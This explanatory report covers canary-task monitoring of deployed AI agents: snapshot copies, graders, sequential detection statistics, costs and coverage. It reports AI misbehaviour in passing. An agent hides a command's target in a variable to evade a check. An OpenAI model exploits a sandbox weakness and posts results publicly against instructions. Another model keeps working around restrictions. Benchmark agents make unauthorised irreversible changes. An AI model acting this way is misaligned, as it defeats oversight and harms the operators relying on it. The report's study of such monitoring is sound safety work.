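In *AGENT-RISK*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared restored agents with live ones, though not on canary tasks. They wanted to predict how often an agent would break its rules under a new "retry gate", a filter that refuses risky actions and lets the agent try something else. In the largest experiment, they recorded 7,200 runs without a gate and saved the agent's sandbox before each suspicious step. They then restored the sandbox to the point where a gate would first have refused an action, rebuilt the agent's context from the log, and let the agent continue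 with the gate on. They compared their predictions with live runs that had the gate from the start.

| Setting | Runs continued from a restored state | Predicted rate of rule-breaking | Live rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate 1, command-line agent | 14% | 27.9% | 28.8% |
| Gate 2, same agent | 41% | 15.8% | 16.5% |
| Weaker command-line agent | 40% | 2.9% | 3.0% |
| Airline booking agent | 13% | 49.8% | 49.8% |

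All four predictions fell within margins the researchers had set in advance, and the live rate was always 0.1 to 0.8 percentage points higher than predicted. In the airline setting, they rebuilt the state by repeating logged database changes instead of restoring a sandbox snapshot.

The totals may overstate the copies' accuracy, because much of each prediction came from logged runs in which the gate would have refused nothing. For gate 1, restored runs made up only 14% of the total. If they caused the whole gap, they broke the rules about 6 percentage points less often than live agents would have from the same point. For gate 2, the same calculation gives less than 2 points. The invoice agent's failure rate rises by 18 points when it degrades, so an error of 6 points would make the change harder to detect but would not hide it.

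Another of their experiments compared snapshots with fresh starts. An agent worked on a task for up to seven steps, then a second agent took over its workspace for up to eight. The second agent broke the rules in 11.5% of 1,600 live relays. The rate was about 11.8% when it started from a snapshot of the first agent's workspace and 17.8% when it started from a clean workspace. A fresh start overstated the problem here, but in Şenol's dialogues it would have hidden a problem, so an operator can't correct fresh-session results by always adjusting them in the same direction.

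These experiments are less informative about an agent with a month of notes. The relay comparison covers only files, because the second agent always began with an empty context. The command-line runs lasted at most 15 steps. All 3,961 continuations in the two-gate experiment were valid, but the checks on the restored sandbox compared only its files. In an earlier version of the procedure, restoration at later steps failed in all ten trials, which suggests that operators should test their snapshots before relying on them.

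The copy should also run on the same model-serving setup as the original. Zhao and colleagues found that a model reproduced all 99 logged runs when they kept the setup fixed, but only 2 after they changed the low-level code that performs its calculations. A change in the model's actions doesn't necessarily change its failure rate, so it makes sense to compare failure rates over many runs.

Even when the copy's average error is small, canaries can miss a fault if the copy leaves out the part of the agent that has degraded. Suppose the invoice agent makes errors because its external memory database contains misleading notes, and the copy starts with an empty database. The copy will pass canaries that the original would fail, and comparing healthy agents with their copies would not reveal the problem. The company can test for this by planting misleading notes in a trial agent's memory and checking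 that its copy also fails.

### Grading the result

The most dependable grader is a program that checks the final state, because it gives the same result every time. For the Brandt canary, it can query the stand-in systems to see whether the invoice is on hold and whether the account on file still ends in 2086. But it can miss a mistake the agent reversed, such as requesting a payment and then cancelling it. With real money, that payment might have gone through.

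Checking the logged actions against rules catches such cases. Zhao and colleagues used a program that checked each command and the resulting file changes against four rules: no network access, no changes to files outside two folders, no destructive commands outside those folders, and no attempt to gain extra privileges. They acknowledge that an agent can evade the command check by hiding a command's target in a variable, although the check on file changes may still catch the result. A grader that combines both kinds of check is harder to fool than one that uses either alone.

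Narrow rules rarely flag a healthy agent, but they miss faults that their authors didn't anticipate. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) tested a rule that compares each tool's result with the forms that tool can return. The rule flagged none of 1,825 healthy runs and caught 46% of the cases in which the experimenters had corrupted the agent's context. It can run on any task because it doesn't need a known answer. A canary can use stricter rules because its author knows the answer and can list the forbidden actions in advance.

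Using stand-in systems limits what a grader can establish. In their canary-tool experiments, Anand and Chattaraj gave agents synthetic tool outputs, so the success score measured whether an agent completed the procedure, not whether the fact it finally reported was right. Likewise, the Brandt canary can show that the agent compares bank accounts, but not that it would handle every unexpected reply from the real bank.

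Some parts of an answer are hard to check with a fixed rule, such as whether the message to the clerk explains the mismatch clearly. A model judge, meaning another language model that grades the text, can do this, but its errors mix with the agent's. If the agent truly fails a share p of canaries, the judge overlooks a share m of the failures, and it wrongly fails a share f of the good answers, then the failure rate that the operator sees is

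p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f

If the grader misses 10% of failures (m) and wrongly fails 5% of correct answers (f), the healthy agent's apparent failure rate rises from 2% to 6.7%, and the degraded agent's from 20% to 22%. A recorded failure is then only 3.3 times as likely from a degraded agent as from a healthy one, down from ten times with perfect grading. One recorded failure raises a 1% suspicion of degradation to about 3%, instead of 9%.

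The f term causes most of the error, because a healthy agent gives many good answers that the judge can wrongly fail. It is also hard to rule out, since even if a judge correctly passes all 200 good messages in a human-checked sample, its rate of false failures could still be as high as 1.5% (at 95% confidence). That is enough to raise the healthy agent's apparent failure rate to about 3.5%. The company should use exact checks wherever it can and use the judge only for the clerk's message. It should also measure p0 and p1 with the judge in place, so that they include its errors.

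### SwarmScore: a worked specification

*SwarmScore V2 Canary* (Stone, 2026) sets out a procedure for testing agents that sell their services in an online marketplace. Each agent gets a reputation score out of 1,000, with up to 100 points for safety. The canaries are prompts designed to provoke misbehaviour, and an agent passes by refusing. They don't measure how accurately an agent does its ordinary work, so an invoice agent that misread every total could still earn all 100 safety points.

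Testing starts when an operator's agents have together completed 25 transactions or 50 sessions within 90 days, or when any one transaction is worth at least $5,000. Counting by operator prevents operators from avoiding the tests by spreading work over many agents. The trigger depends on how much business the agents do, not on signs that a particular agent is getting worse.

The tests run in separate sessions that buyers neither see nor pay for. Each session opens with three to five turns of realistic conversation before the canary prompt, and carries a permanent label so that nobody can confuse it with real work. Keeping the tests separate protects buyers, but because each session starts fresh with a supplied history, the tests are likely to miss faults in the context that an agent has built up during its own work.

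Grading has three tiers:

1. A program looks for known patterns in the agent's reply and gives a verdict if its confidence is at least 0.90. Stone expects this to settle about 80% of tests.
2. Three or more undisclosed language models grade the remaining replies by majority vote, as a pass, a partial pass or a failure. An unclear reply counts as partial, so an agent gains nothing by being deliberately vague.
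3. A human expert reviews a verdict if the operator appeals within seven days.

The vote helps only if the judges make different mistakes. If each of three judges is wrong about 10% of replies, independently of the others, the majority is wrong about 2.8% of them. If they all make the same mistakes, the figure stays at 10%.

The draft requires a library of at least 50 prompts. Each month the maintainers retire the most-used 10% and add 10 to 15 new variants, to keep agents from memorising the tests. A leaked prompt that is rarely used could stay in the library for a long time.

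An agent needs at least 10 tests within 90 days to receive a safety score. Ten tests are too few to rule out a degraded agent, because at the invoice agent's failure rates, 11% of degraded agents would pass ten canaries in a row. The 90-day window also makes the score slow to reflect new failures. The draft's sample record has 18 tests in 90 days, or one every five days. If an agent with a perfect record suddenly failed every test, and all tests had equal weight, its score would take about 40 days to fall below 60, the level at which the operator gets a warning and 30 days to fix the problem.

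The score itself is a weighted average:

safety score = 100 · Σ(v·w) / Σw

Here v is 1 for a pass, 0.5 for a partial pass and 0 for a failure, and the weight w runs from 0.3 for a minor matter to 1.5 for a critical one. The draft's own example gives a score of 75, but the correct score is 89. The example has eight tests of weight 1.0 (seven passes and one partial), three of weight 0.6 (two passes and one failure) and one pass of weight 0.3. The weighted values add up to 7.5 + 1.2 + 0.3 = 9.0, and the weights to 8.0 + 1.8 + 0.3 = 10.1. The draft divides 9.0 by 12.0, the number of tests, instead of by 10.1. The difference matters because the top trust tier requires a safety score of at least 80.

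The draft is on the website of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, but it is an individual submission by Stone, of the company SwarmSync.AI, and not a standard. A September 2026 revision, which expires in March 2027, replaced the March version. The revision no longer claims that separate sessions eliminate harm to buyers, only that they reduce the risk, but it doesn't correct the arithmetic error.

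Stone also lists eight assumptions that still need validation. One is that the pattern matching classifies at least 80% of clear cases correctly, with a review if false positives exceed 5%. These figures are targets, and the draft reports no measured error rates for the patterns or the model judges. Another is that agents with higher safety scores cause fewer real incidents, which would make the scores useful to a buyer. The draft calls for all eight to be validated before public launch, but its rollout plan schedules general availability for month 8 and the assessment of the assumption about incidents for month 12.

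## How much sooner does a higher canary rate reveal a degraded agent?

Running canaries five times as often under the same alarm rule reveals a degraded agent in a fifth of the time, but also produces false alarms five times as often. An operator can use some of the extra results to apply a stricter rule, and so detect degradation sooner and with fewer false alarms than at the original rate. The gain is large if a degraded agent fails canaries often, as the invoice agent does, but detection can take months even at a high rate if the agent rarely fails them.

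### Waiting for the first failure

Suppose a degraded agent fails each canary with probability p1, regardless of how it did on the others. It passes m canaries in a row with probability (1 − p1)^m, so the chance of at least one failure in m canaries is

1 − (1 − p1)^m

For the degraded invoice agent, with p1 = 20%, this comes to 67% for five canaries, 89% for ten and 96% for 14.

To find the average wait, let W be the mean number of canaries up to and including the first failure. The agent always takes one canary, and with probability 1 − p1 it passes and the wait starts again, so W = 1 + (1 − p1)W, which gives W = 1/p1. If the alarm goes off at the first failure and the agent gets n evenly spaced canaries a day, the mean detection delay is

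1 / (n · p1) days

At 2 canaries a day, a degraded agent takes 2.5 days on average to fail one. In that time it handles 500 real invoices and mishandles about 90 more than a healthy agent would. At 10 a day, it takes half a day, or 100 invoices and 18 extra errors. About 4% of degraded agents pass their first 14 canaries by chance, which takes a week at 2 a day but about 1.4 days at 10.

Further increases in the rate save less and less time. Going from 2 to 10 canaries a day saves two days, while going from 10 to 50 saves only 0.4 of a day, so the best rate depends on what canaries cost. Spacing also matters, because if the company runs all ten canaries in one batch at night, a fault that begins in the morning affects a full day's invoices before any canary can reveal it.

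The same formula with p0 in place of p1 gives the time between false alarms. A healthy invoice agent sets off the one-failure rule once every 25 days at 2 canaries a day, and once every 5 days at 10. If agents become degraded about once in 100 days, the clerks at the higher rate would get roughly 20 false alarms for every real one, and would probably soon stop taking the alarms seriously.

### Requiring more than one failure

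A stricter rule waits for several failures within a batch. The chance of at least c failures in m canaries is

1 − Σ C(m, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(m − k), summed over k from 0 to c − 1

where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose which k canaries fail. For two or more failures in 10, a degraded agent gives 1 − 0.107 − 0.268, or 62%, and a healthy one gives 1 − 0.817 − 0.167, or 1.6%. Three or more failures in 20 catches 79% of degraded agents and flags 0.7% of healthy ones.

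The next table converts these chances into days, assuming that the company grades one batch after another and that the degradation starts at the beginning of a batch.

| Alarm rule | Mean delay at 2 a day | Time between false alarms at 2 a day | Mean delay at 10 a day | Time between false alarms at 10 a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 failure | 2.5 days | 25 days | 0.5 days | 5 days |
| 2 or more in 10 | 8 days | 309 days | 1.6 days | 62 days |
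| 3 or more in 20 | 12.6 days | about 4 years | 2.5 days | 283 days |

The main statistical argument for a higher canary rate is that it allows fast detection with few false alarms. At 2 canaries a day, the company has to choose between frequent false alarms and a delay of a week or more. At 10 a day, it can wait for three failures in 20 canaries and still detect degradation in 2.5 days on average. The one-failure rule at 2 a day is as fast, but it raises a false alarm every 25 days instead of every 283.

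### Why repeated looks cause false alarms

Grading canaries in separate batches wastes some evidence, because two failures in a row don't count together if one ends a batch and the other begins the next. The company could instead check the last ten canaries after every new result. Two failures among them would then reveal a degraded agent after about 11 canaries on average, down from 16. But a healthy agent would set off a false alarm about every 350 canaries instead of every 620, because the overlapping checks also count pairs of chance failures that separate batches would split.

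The same thing happens with a running total. Suppose that after each canary the company tests, at the usual 5% significance level, whether the agent has failed more often than a healthy agent plausibly would. Any single test has at most a 5% chance of flagging a healthy agent. But the chance that at least one test flags it is about 10% within the first 41 canaries and 14% within the first 99, and it approaches 100% if testing continues indefinitely. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* warns against treating an interval meant for one look at a fixed sample as if it were valid at every look.

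*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) describes a detector that checks each token (a word or part of a word) for signs that a model has begun to make things up. To keep false alarms to 1% of replies when a reply has about 120 tokens, the detector can misfire on only about one token in 10,000. Similarly, if an agent gets 300 canaries a month, the rule can misfire on only about one canary in 30,000 to keep false alarms to 1% of months. The average number of canaries between false alarms is a clearer measure because it doesn't depend on the length of the period.

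### Sequential tests

Sequential tests allow for a look after every result. Wald (1945), in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, introduced the sequential probability ratio test, which keeps a running sum of evidence. Each result adds the logarithm of how much more likely it is from a degraded agent than from a healthy one:

- A failure adds ln(p1/p0) = ln(0.20/0.02) = ln 10, or 2.303.
- A pass adds ln((1 − p1)/(1 − p0)) = ln(0.80/0.98), or −0.203.

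If the agent passes one canary, fails the next and passes a third, the sum goes from 0 to −0.203, then to 2.100 and 1.897. The test classifies the agent as degraded when the sum reaches ln((1 − β)/α), and as healthy when it falls to ln(β/(1 − α)), where α is the tolerated chance of a false alarm and β the tolerated chance of missing a degraded agent. With α = 1% and β = 5%, the limits are 4.55 and −2.99, so an agent is classified as degraded if it fails its first two canaries and as healthy if it passes its first 15.

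This test takes about 17 canaries on average for a degraded agent and 20 for a healthy one. A test with a fixed number of canaries would need 37 to meet the same two error limits, because it can't stop early when the results are clear.

However, Wald's test assumes that the agent was either healthy or degraded throughout, whereas a working agent may degrade after months of good results. If the software kept adding to one sum, 300 canaries from a healthy agent would bring the sum to about −46. If the agent then degraded, it would take about 150 more canaries to bring the sum back to zero.

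A CUSUM (cumulative sum) chart, which E. S. Page published in 1954, solves this by never letting the sum fall below zero:

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + x(t))

Here x(t) is 2.303 for a failure and −0.203 for a pass, and the alarm goes off when S reaches a chosen limit. With a limit of 4, a failure raises S from 0 to 2.303, two passes lower it to 1.897, and another failure raises it to 4.199, which sets off the alarm. If the agent instead passes the next 12 canaries after the first failure, S returns to 0.

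With this limit, the CUSUM chart detects the degraded invoice agent after about 13 canaries on average and gives a false alarm about every 740 canaries. The batch rule of two failures in 10 is slower, at 16 canaries, and gives false alarms more often, every 620. At 10 canaries a day, the CUSUM chart takes 1.3 days on average to detect the degraded agent and gives a false alarm about every 74 days. At 2 a day, it takes 6.6 days and gives a false alarm about once a year.

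Time-uniform methods instead limit the chance of error across all looks together. In the simplest version, the software tracks Wald's sum without the lower limit and raises an alarm if the sum reaches ln 20, about 3.0. A healthy agent has at most a 5% chance of setting off the alarm, however many times the operator looks. Another version divides a total error budget among the looks. If look number j gets a share proportional to 1/j², a 5% budget allows a 3% chance of error at the first look and 0.03% at the tenth. A confidence sequence applies the same idea to estimates. It gives an interval for the failure rate after every canary, with, say, a 95% chance that all the intervals contain the true rate. These intervals are wider than ordinary ones.

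A cap on the chance of ever raising a false alarm is useful for a trial with an end date. For an agent that works indefinitely, a long average time between false alarms is usually a more practical goal, and CUSUM is designed for that.

*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) shows that a monitor that limits false alarms can be slow to detect a decline. The researchers monitored a small question-answering model and, from step 200, began adding questions too hard for it. Its error risk passed the permitted level at step 280. Their method, designed for cases with few human labels, raised the alarm at about step 500, and a comparison method did so at about step 530. False alarms stayed below the 15% target throughout. The experiment simulated a decline in one model, so the delay of about 220 steps doesn't predict how long canaries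 would take.

### What changes the delay

The speed of detection depends on how much evidence an average canary provides about a degraded agent:

D = p1 · ln(p1/p0) + (1 − p1) · ln((1 − p1)/(1 − p0))

For the invoice agent, D is 0.30. Once false alarms are uncommon, making them ten times rarer adds roughly ln 10 / D, or about 8 canaries, to the detection delay. That is less than a day at 10 canaries a day and about four days at 2, so a stricter rule adds less delay when the canary rate is higher.

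Smaller declines are much harder to detect. If the failure rate rises from 2% to only 5%, D falls to 0.016, so the company needs about 18 times as many canaries for the same amount of evidence. The CUSUM chart above would be a poor choice for this decline, because its weights make the sum drift downwards on average whenever the failure rate is below about 8%. The company could run a second chart on the same results with p1 set to 5%. This would require no extra canaries but would add some false alarms.

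*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* avoids choosing p1 by running CUSUM on how surprising an agent's behaviour is compared with healthy runs. But the operator still has to know what healthy behaviour looks like, which is difficult to measure. If a healthy agent fails 4 of 200 trial canaries, its true failure rate could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 5%. If p0 is 4% rather than 2%, the rule of two failures in 10 would flag 5.8% of healthy batches instead of 1.6%, and the stricter rule of three in 20 would flag 4.4% instead of 0.7%, a larger proportional increase.

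Healthy systems also differ from one another. *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade* (2026) calibrated alarms on two healthy training runs of a small language model and tested them on a third healthy run. Each of the three runs took a turn as the test run, and the alarms fired every time, even though the thresholds were 12 to 20 times the ordinary noise within a run. The same problem could arise if a company measures p0 on two invoice agents and applies it to a hundred.

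One response is to let each agent's recent record set its baseline, but this can hide gradual decline. Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026), in *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, simulated five agents that learned from one another. A fixed baseline repeatedly flagged their normal learning, while a baseline drawn from the latest 200 steps mostly did not. The researchers then made one agent give bad answers. The moving baseline clearly caught the change when it happened over 10 steps, but when it happened over 800 steps, the baseline moved with it and the measurements stayed mostly within limits. The right answers to canary tasks don't change as an agent learns, so the company can keep p0 fixed at its value when it accepted the agent.

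Canaries also differ in difficulty, and a run of hard ones can look like degradation. Hospitals have a similar problem when they monitor surgeons, because some patients are much sicker than others. *Monitoring surgical performance using risk-adjusted cumulative sum charts* (2000) adapts CUSUM to account for each patient's risk, using heart surgery data in which 6.6% of patients died within 30 days. Similarly, each type of canary can have its own p0 and p1. If a healthy agent fails an easy canary 0.5% of the time and a degraded agent fails it 10% of the time, a failure adds ln 20, or 3.0, to the CUSUM score. On a hard canary with failure rates of 10% and 40%, a failure adds only ln 4, or 1.4.

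These calculations assume that canary results are independent. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, argues that a deployed model's outputs depend on earlier exchanges and that monitoring should allow for this. Ten canaries run on copies of the same snapshot share one context, so they may all pass or fail together. If their results have a correlation of 0.2, they provide about as much information about the failure rate as 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.2), or 3.6, independent canaries. Raising the rate from 2 to 10 a day then brings less than a fivefold gain, unless the operator takes new snapshots through the day.

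### What one failure proves

The chance that an agent is degraded after it fails a canary depends on how likely degradation was beforehand. If that earlier probability is π, Bayes' rule gives

P(degraded after a failure) = π · p1 / (π · p1 + (1 − π) · p0)

One failed canary raises the probability that an invoice agent is degraded from 1% to only about 9%. Of 1,000 agents, 10 are degraded and about 2 of those fail their next canary, but so do about 20 of the 990 healthy ones. If 10% of the agents are degraded, 20 of the 100 degraded agents and 18 of the 900 healthy ones fail, so one failure raises the probability to 53%.

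Each passed canary multiplies the odds that the agent is degraded by 0.80/0.98, or 0.816. About 12 passes in a row bring the probability of degradation from 10% back down to 1%. That takes six days at 2 canaries a day and just over one day at 10.

A risk score can also affect the alarm directly, by setting the starting probability in Bayes' rule. Suppose the company stops an agent once it is more likely than not to be degraded. An agent that starts with a 1% chance of being degraded has to fail two canaries in a row, while one that starts at 10% has to fail only one. An accurate risk score can therefore shorten the delay for high-risk agents even at the same canary rate. If the score wrongly rates a sound agent as high-risk, the company will stop that agent after a single failure.

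Real detectors show the same effect of rare faults. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tested a detector for false successes, which are runs where an agent reports success but has failed. When the detector flagged the most suspicious 10% of runs, it caught 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the best model judge, but half of the flagged runs were false alarms. These figures imply that about 7% of all runs were false successes, so wrongly flagging only about 5% of the other runs produced as many false alarms as correct flags.

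### Rare failures and clean records

If a degraded agent makes a certain mistake on only 0.5% of the canaries designed to reveal it, the company needs about 600 of those canaries for a 95% chance of seeing the mistake at least once (roughly 3/p1, where p1 is the error rate). Running 600 canaries takes 60 days at 10 a day and 300 days at 2 a day. At the same error rate on 200 real invoices a day, the agent would make the mistake about 60 times in 60 days.

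One failure in 600 is also weak evidence of degradation unless healthy agents almost never make that mistake. A rise in the overall failure rate from 2% to 2.5% would be hard to distinguish from ordinary failures, because D is then about 0.0006, a five-hundredth of its value for the invoice agent. The company should therefore record serious mistakes, such as paying an unknown account, separately from minor ones. Combining results from similar agents can also shorten the wait if they have the same fault.

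A clean record is weak evidence against rare failures for the same reason. After m passes and no failures, the upper end of the 95% interval for the failure rate is

1 − 0.025^(1/m)

If an agent passes every canary, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for its failure rate is 37% after 8 canaries and 21% after 16. Bringing it below 2% takes 183 passes, which is about 18 days at 10 canaries a day or three months at 2 a day.

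Khurdi (2026), in *No Task Fails Every Time*, tested how often short audits miss damage. Nine models each did 20 tasks on customer service and IT records. Most tasks ran 8 or 16 times per model, with a fresh database each time. After each run, a program compared the database with its starting state and counted unauthorised, irreversible changes as damage. No model caused damage on every run of any task, so a single run could miss the damage a model sometimes caused on that task.

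Khurdi developed the tests on four models, and 13 combinations of model and task produced damage. On average, a single run of one of these combinations was clean 80% of the time. For three models held back for confirmation, the figure was 57.5%, but it comes from only five such combinations, fewer than the minimum of eight that Khurdi had set in advance. The 80% figure is also weakened because two of its four models were used to adjust the difficulty of the tasks.

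Claude Opus 4.6 caused damage on only one task, where it had to reopen an incident but refuse to advance an IT change that lacked a required approval. It caused damage in 5 of 32 runs, or 16%. An auditor who ran the task once would therefore miss the problem 84% of the time, and would need about 18 runs to reduce that chance to 5%.

Khurdi designed the tasks to cause occasional damage, so these rates don't show how often agents cause damage in ordinary work. The runs also started fresh, and none involved an agent that had degraded over time. The runs still support treating a canary result as a matter of chance, even when the same model repeats the same task.

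A weak grader also lengthens the wait. Across all the released results for the approval task, the benchmark's own checks scored 21 of 58 damaging runs as successes because they covered only the fields that the task named. If a canary grader missed the same share of failures, the mean wait for the first recorded failure would be more than 50% longer.

The choice of canaries can matter more than their number. If the company drew canaries evenly from Khurdi's 20 tasks, Opus 4.6 would cause damage on about 0.8% of them, and the mean wait would be 128 canaries. If every canary were the approval task, the mean wait would be about 6 canaries. Using only that task would shorten the wait about twentyfold, whereas raising the rate from 2 to 10 a day would shorten it fivefold, but the company would have to know in advance which task to use.

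## What does the monitoring cost, and which failures does it miss?

For the invoice agent, the best canary rate is about 10 a day under the assumptions below. The canaries then cost $5 a day, and the errors the agent makes before an alarm cost another $5 on average. Failures that none of the canaries test can cost far more, $120 a day in one example, and raising the canary rate does not reduce that cost.

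### What one canary costs

An operator pays for model calls, for the time people spend writing canaries and investigating false alarms, and occasionally for damage a canary causes. The token prices in this table are the list prices for Claude Opus 4.6 given in *Insights Generator* (2026), and the other amounts are invented for the invoice agent.

| Cost | Assumption | Per canary |
|---|---|---|
| Model calls | The agent reads 25,000 tokens at $5 per million and writes 1,000 at $25 per million. | $0.15 |
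| Writing and renewal | $50 of an employee's time yields 500 canaries for a group of agents. | $0.10 |
| False alarms | A healthy agent fails 2% of canaries, and each failure costs $10 to investigate. | $0.20 |
| Mishaps | One canary in 40,000 does $2,000 of damage. | $0.05 |
| Displaced work | None, because the canaries run on snapshot copies. | $0 |
| Total | | $0.50 |

The cost of model calls depends heavily on the task. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) puts the cost of running one model through OSWorld, a benchmark of more than 300 tasks for agents that operate a computer's screen, at up to thousands of dollars. That is as much as several dollars a task, roughly ten times the total in the table. Short questions cost far less. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, calculated that asking a model 100 multiple-choice algebra questions every hour for a year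 would cost $332 at GPT-4.1's prices, or about $0.0004 a question. But such questions don't test how an agent uses its tools or its memory.

Investigating false alarms could easily cost more than running the canaries. *Insights Generator* reports tests of five systems that use models to diagnose problems in collections of agent records. The systems averaged $5 to $44 and 15 to 48 minutes per analysis. Looking into one failed canary is a smaller job, so these figures are only a rough guide. At $44 per investigation, false alarms alone would add $0.88 to the cost of each canary.

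Test runs can also have effects that the operator can't undo. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal evaluation in which a model was told to post its results only to the company's chat system. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, then also posted the results on a public website. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other people had already seen the method and used it in their own work. An invoice canary is much less likely to go wrong like this, but any test can cause a real incident if the agent can act outside its test environment.

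The table shows zero for displaced work only because the company runs its canaries on copies of the agent. If it ran ten a day in the live session of a fully occupied agent, the agent would have to postpone about 5% of the day's invoices.

### The best rate for one agent

Let k be the cost of one canary and L the daily loss from a degraded agent. The canaries cost kn a day. With probability h, a healthy agent becomes degraded on a given day, and it then loses L a day until it fails a canary, which takes 1/(n·p1) days on average. The expected daily cost is therefore

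C(n) = kn + hL / (n·p1)

A higher rate increases the first term and reduces the second. The slope of the curve is k − hL/(n²·p1), which is zero when

n = √(hL / (k·p1))

A degraded invoice agent mishandles 36 more invoices a day than a healthy one. If each costs about $28 to fix, the daily loss L is about $1,000. With k at $0.50, h at 1% and p1 at 20%, the best rate is √(10 / 0.1), or 10 canaries a day, for a total cost of $10 a day. At the best rate, the company always spends as much on canaries as it expects to lose before detection.

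| Canaries a day | Daily cost at a hazard of 1% | Daily cost at a hazard of 4% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $26.00 | $101.00 |
| 5 | $12.50 | $42.50 |
| 10 | $10.00 | $25.00 |
| 20 | $12.50 | $20.00 |
| 50 | $26.00 | $29.00 |

If the hazard quadruples, the best rate only doubles, to 20 canaries a day, at a cost of $20 a day. Staying at 10 canaries a day would cost $25, so adjusting the rate saves $5 a day. The saving is modest because the cost curve is flat near its lowest point. A fourfold error in the estimate of h, L or k would lead an operator to run half or twice the best number of canaries, which costs only 25% more than necessary.

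That tolerance matters because few operators know their hazard. At least one cause of degradation, a change to the underlying model, can be measured. Chauvin and colleagues tested 189 models served by ten providers every hour for more than four months. At six of the providers, they detected between 0.8 and 2.2 changes per served model per year. If every change degraded the agent, model changes would add 0.2% to 0.6% a day to the hazard, but many changes probably do no harm.

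The formula assumes that h is small, so the agent is healthy nearly all the time, and that the company stops the agent at the first failed canary. It counts false alarms only through k. The CUSUM chart described earlier is slower to detect a degraded agent but raises far fewer false alarms, so it becomes cheaper than the first-failure rule once a false alarm costs more than about $29 to investigate. If a false alarm costs $10, the first-failure rule costs $10 a day and the chart about $13, each at its own best rate.

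One-off costs affect whether canaries are worth having, but not the best rate. *Doomed from the Start* (2026) sets out the break-even point for a monitor that stops failing runs early, which depends on the one-time cost and the saving per run, net of monitoring costs. If monitoring costs more per run than it saves, the monitor never pays for itself. Suppose the invoice company spends $3,000 on stand-in systems and baseline tests, and would otherwise take 30 days to notice that its agent had degraded. Without canaries, its expected loss is 1% × $1,000 × 30, or $300 a day. Canaries that reveal every kind of degradation reduce this to $10 a day, so the company recovers its $3,000 in less than two weeks.

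### Why coverage can matter more than rate

Canaries rarely reveal every kind of degradation. Let c be the coverage, here the share of degradations that at least one type of canary can reveal, and let T be the number of days the others last before somebody notices them by other means. The uncovered ones add

(1 − c) · h · L · T

to the daily cost. If the canaries can't reveal 40% of degradations, and these last 30 days, the extra cost is 0.4 × 0.01 × $1,000 × 30, or $120 a day. The canary rate doesn't appear in this formula, so even a thousand canaries a day would leave the $120 untouched. Raising coverage from 60% to 70% would save about $29 a day, nearly three times what the company pays for canaries and undetected errors together when coverage is complete.

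Wider coverage makes each canary less effective. Suppose there are five equally common kinds of fault, each revealed by only one type of canary, and a degraded agent has just one of them. If the company tests for three kinds, the best rate is about 13 canaries a day, and the total cost is $133, including $120 for the two untested kinds. If it tests for all five, the best rate rises to about 22 canaries a day, but the total cost falls to $22.

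An operator who widens coverage should also track each type of canary separately. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) tested monitors for detecting falling scores in the output of a language model product. In a partly simulated experiment, quality fell on only one topic. A monitor that pooled all topics never detected a mild decline, even when a strong model judged 30% of the outputs, while one that kept a separate record for each topic detected it on the same budget. Keeping separate records increases the chance of a false alarm, so Li's monitor requires stronger evidence from each topic.

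The company can estimate coverage by counting how many of its past incidents a canary would have revealed. An exact measurement would require a complete list of possible failures, which nobody has. The estimate is probably too high, because people tend to write canaries for failures they have already seen.

### Failures that canaries miss

The hardest failures to catch are those nobody has thought to test for. OpenAI found one in 2026 when it gave some staff access to a model that works on its own for long periods. Earlier models usually stopped when they met a restriction, but this one kept looking for ways around it, sometimes through a series of steps that each looked acceptable. OpenAI's existing evaluations had not captured this behaviour. The company noticed it because it had limited the model's use and was monitoring the model closely, and then paused access.

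OpenAI then built new evaluations from the incidents and added a monitor that follows a whole session and can interrupt it. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and it judged the missed ones to be low in severity. OpenAI gives no detection rates, and nobody outside the company appears to have checked the result. The same approach would work for canaries, since a company can turn every incident into a new canary, but it addresses a type of failure only after the first incident has done its damage.

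Canaries that test for a rare failure can catch it, but the operator has to pay for more of them. If a degraded agent makes a certain mistake on only 0.5% of the canaries that test for it, and the loss is still $1,000 a day, the best rate rises to 63 canaries a day, at a total cost of $63. Random audits also have trouble with rare failures. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) proposes audits to check whether people still understand research that AI has done for them. When failures are too rare for random audits to find early, it proposes using risk cues to choose what to audit.

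Some failures occur only with particular inputs or circumstances. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes such a fault in its coding agent in spring 2026. A change was supposed to clear the model's older reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Instead, the software cleared it at every later turn, so the agent became forgetful and repetitive. The change had passed code reviews and automated tests, and it stayed in place for 15 days. Anthropic credits user reports with allowing it to find and fix this fault and two others from the same period.

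Canaries run in fresh sessions or on copies of sessions in constant use would have missed that fault. An operator could run some on copies of sessions that had been idle for an hour, but only if somebody suspected that idle time mattered. Anthropic also found that its tests had missed another of the faults, which came from an instruction to keep replies short. Weeks of testing had shown no decline before it added the instruction, but performance later fell by 3% on one evaluation in a broader set.

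Canaries can miss a single irreversible mistake because the agent may not have degraded before making it. Suppose a healthy agent has a one-in-a-million chance, on each invoice, of sending $500,000 to a fraudster. At 200 invoices a day, the expected loss is $100 a day, although the mistake would happen only about once every 14 years. No affordable number of canaries could measure such a small chance, and failing a canary after the payment would not recover the money.

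Partnership on AI's 2025 report *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* was written by people from companies, universities and civil society groups. It bases the need for monitoring on three factors: how much is at stake, whether the agent's actions can be reversed, and what its design allows it to do, such as keep a memory or choose its own tools. The report's examples of irreversible actions include making payments, overwriting data and sending messages. It recommends monitors that watch the agent as it works and can halt it or call in a person. Canaries only sample an agent's behaviour, so they can't watch and intervene in this way.

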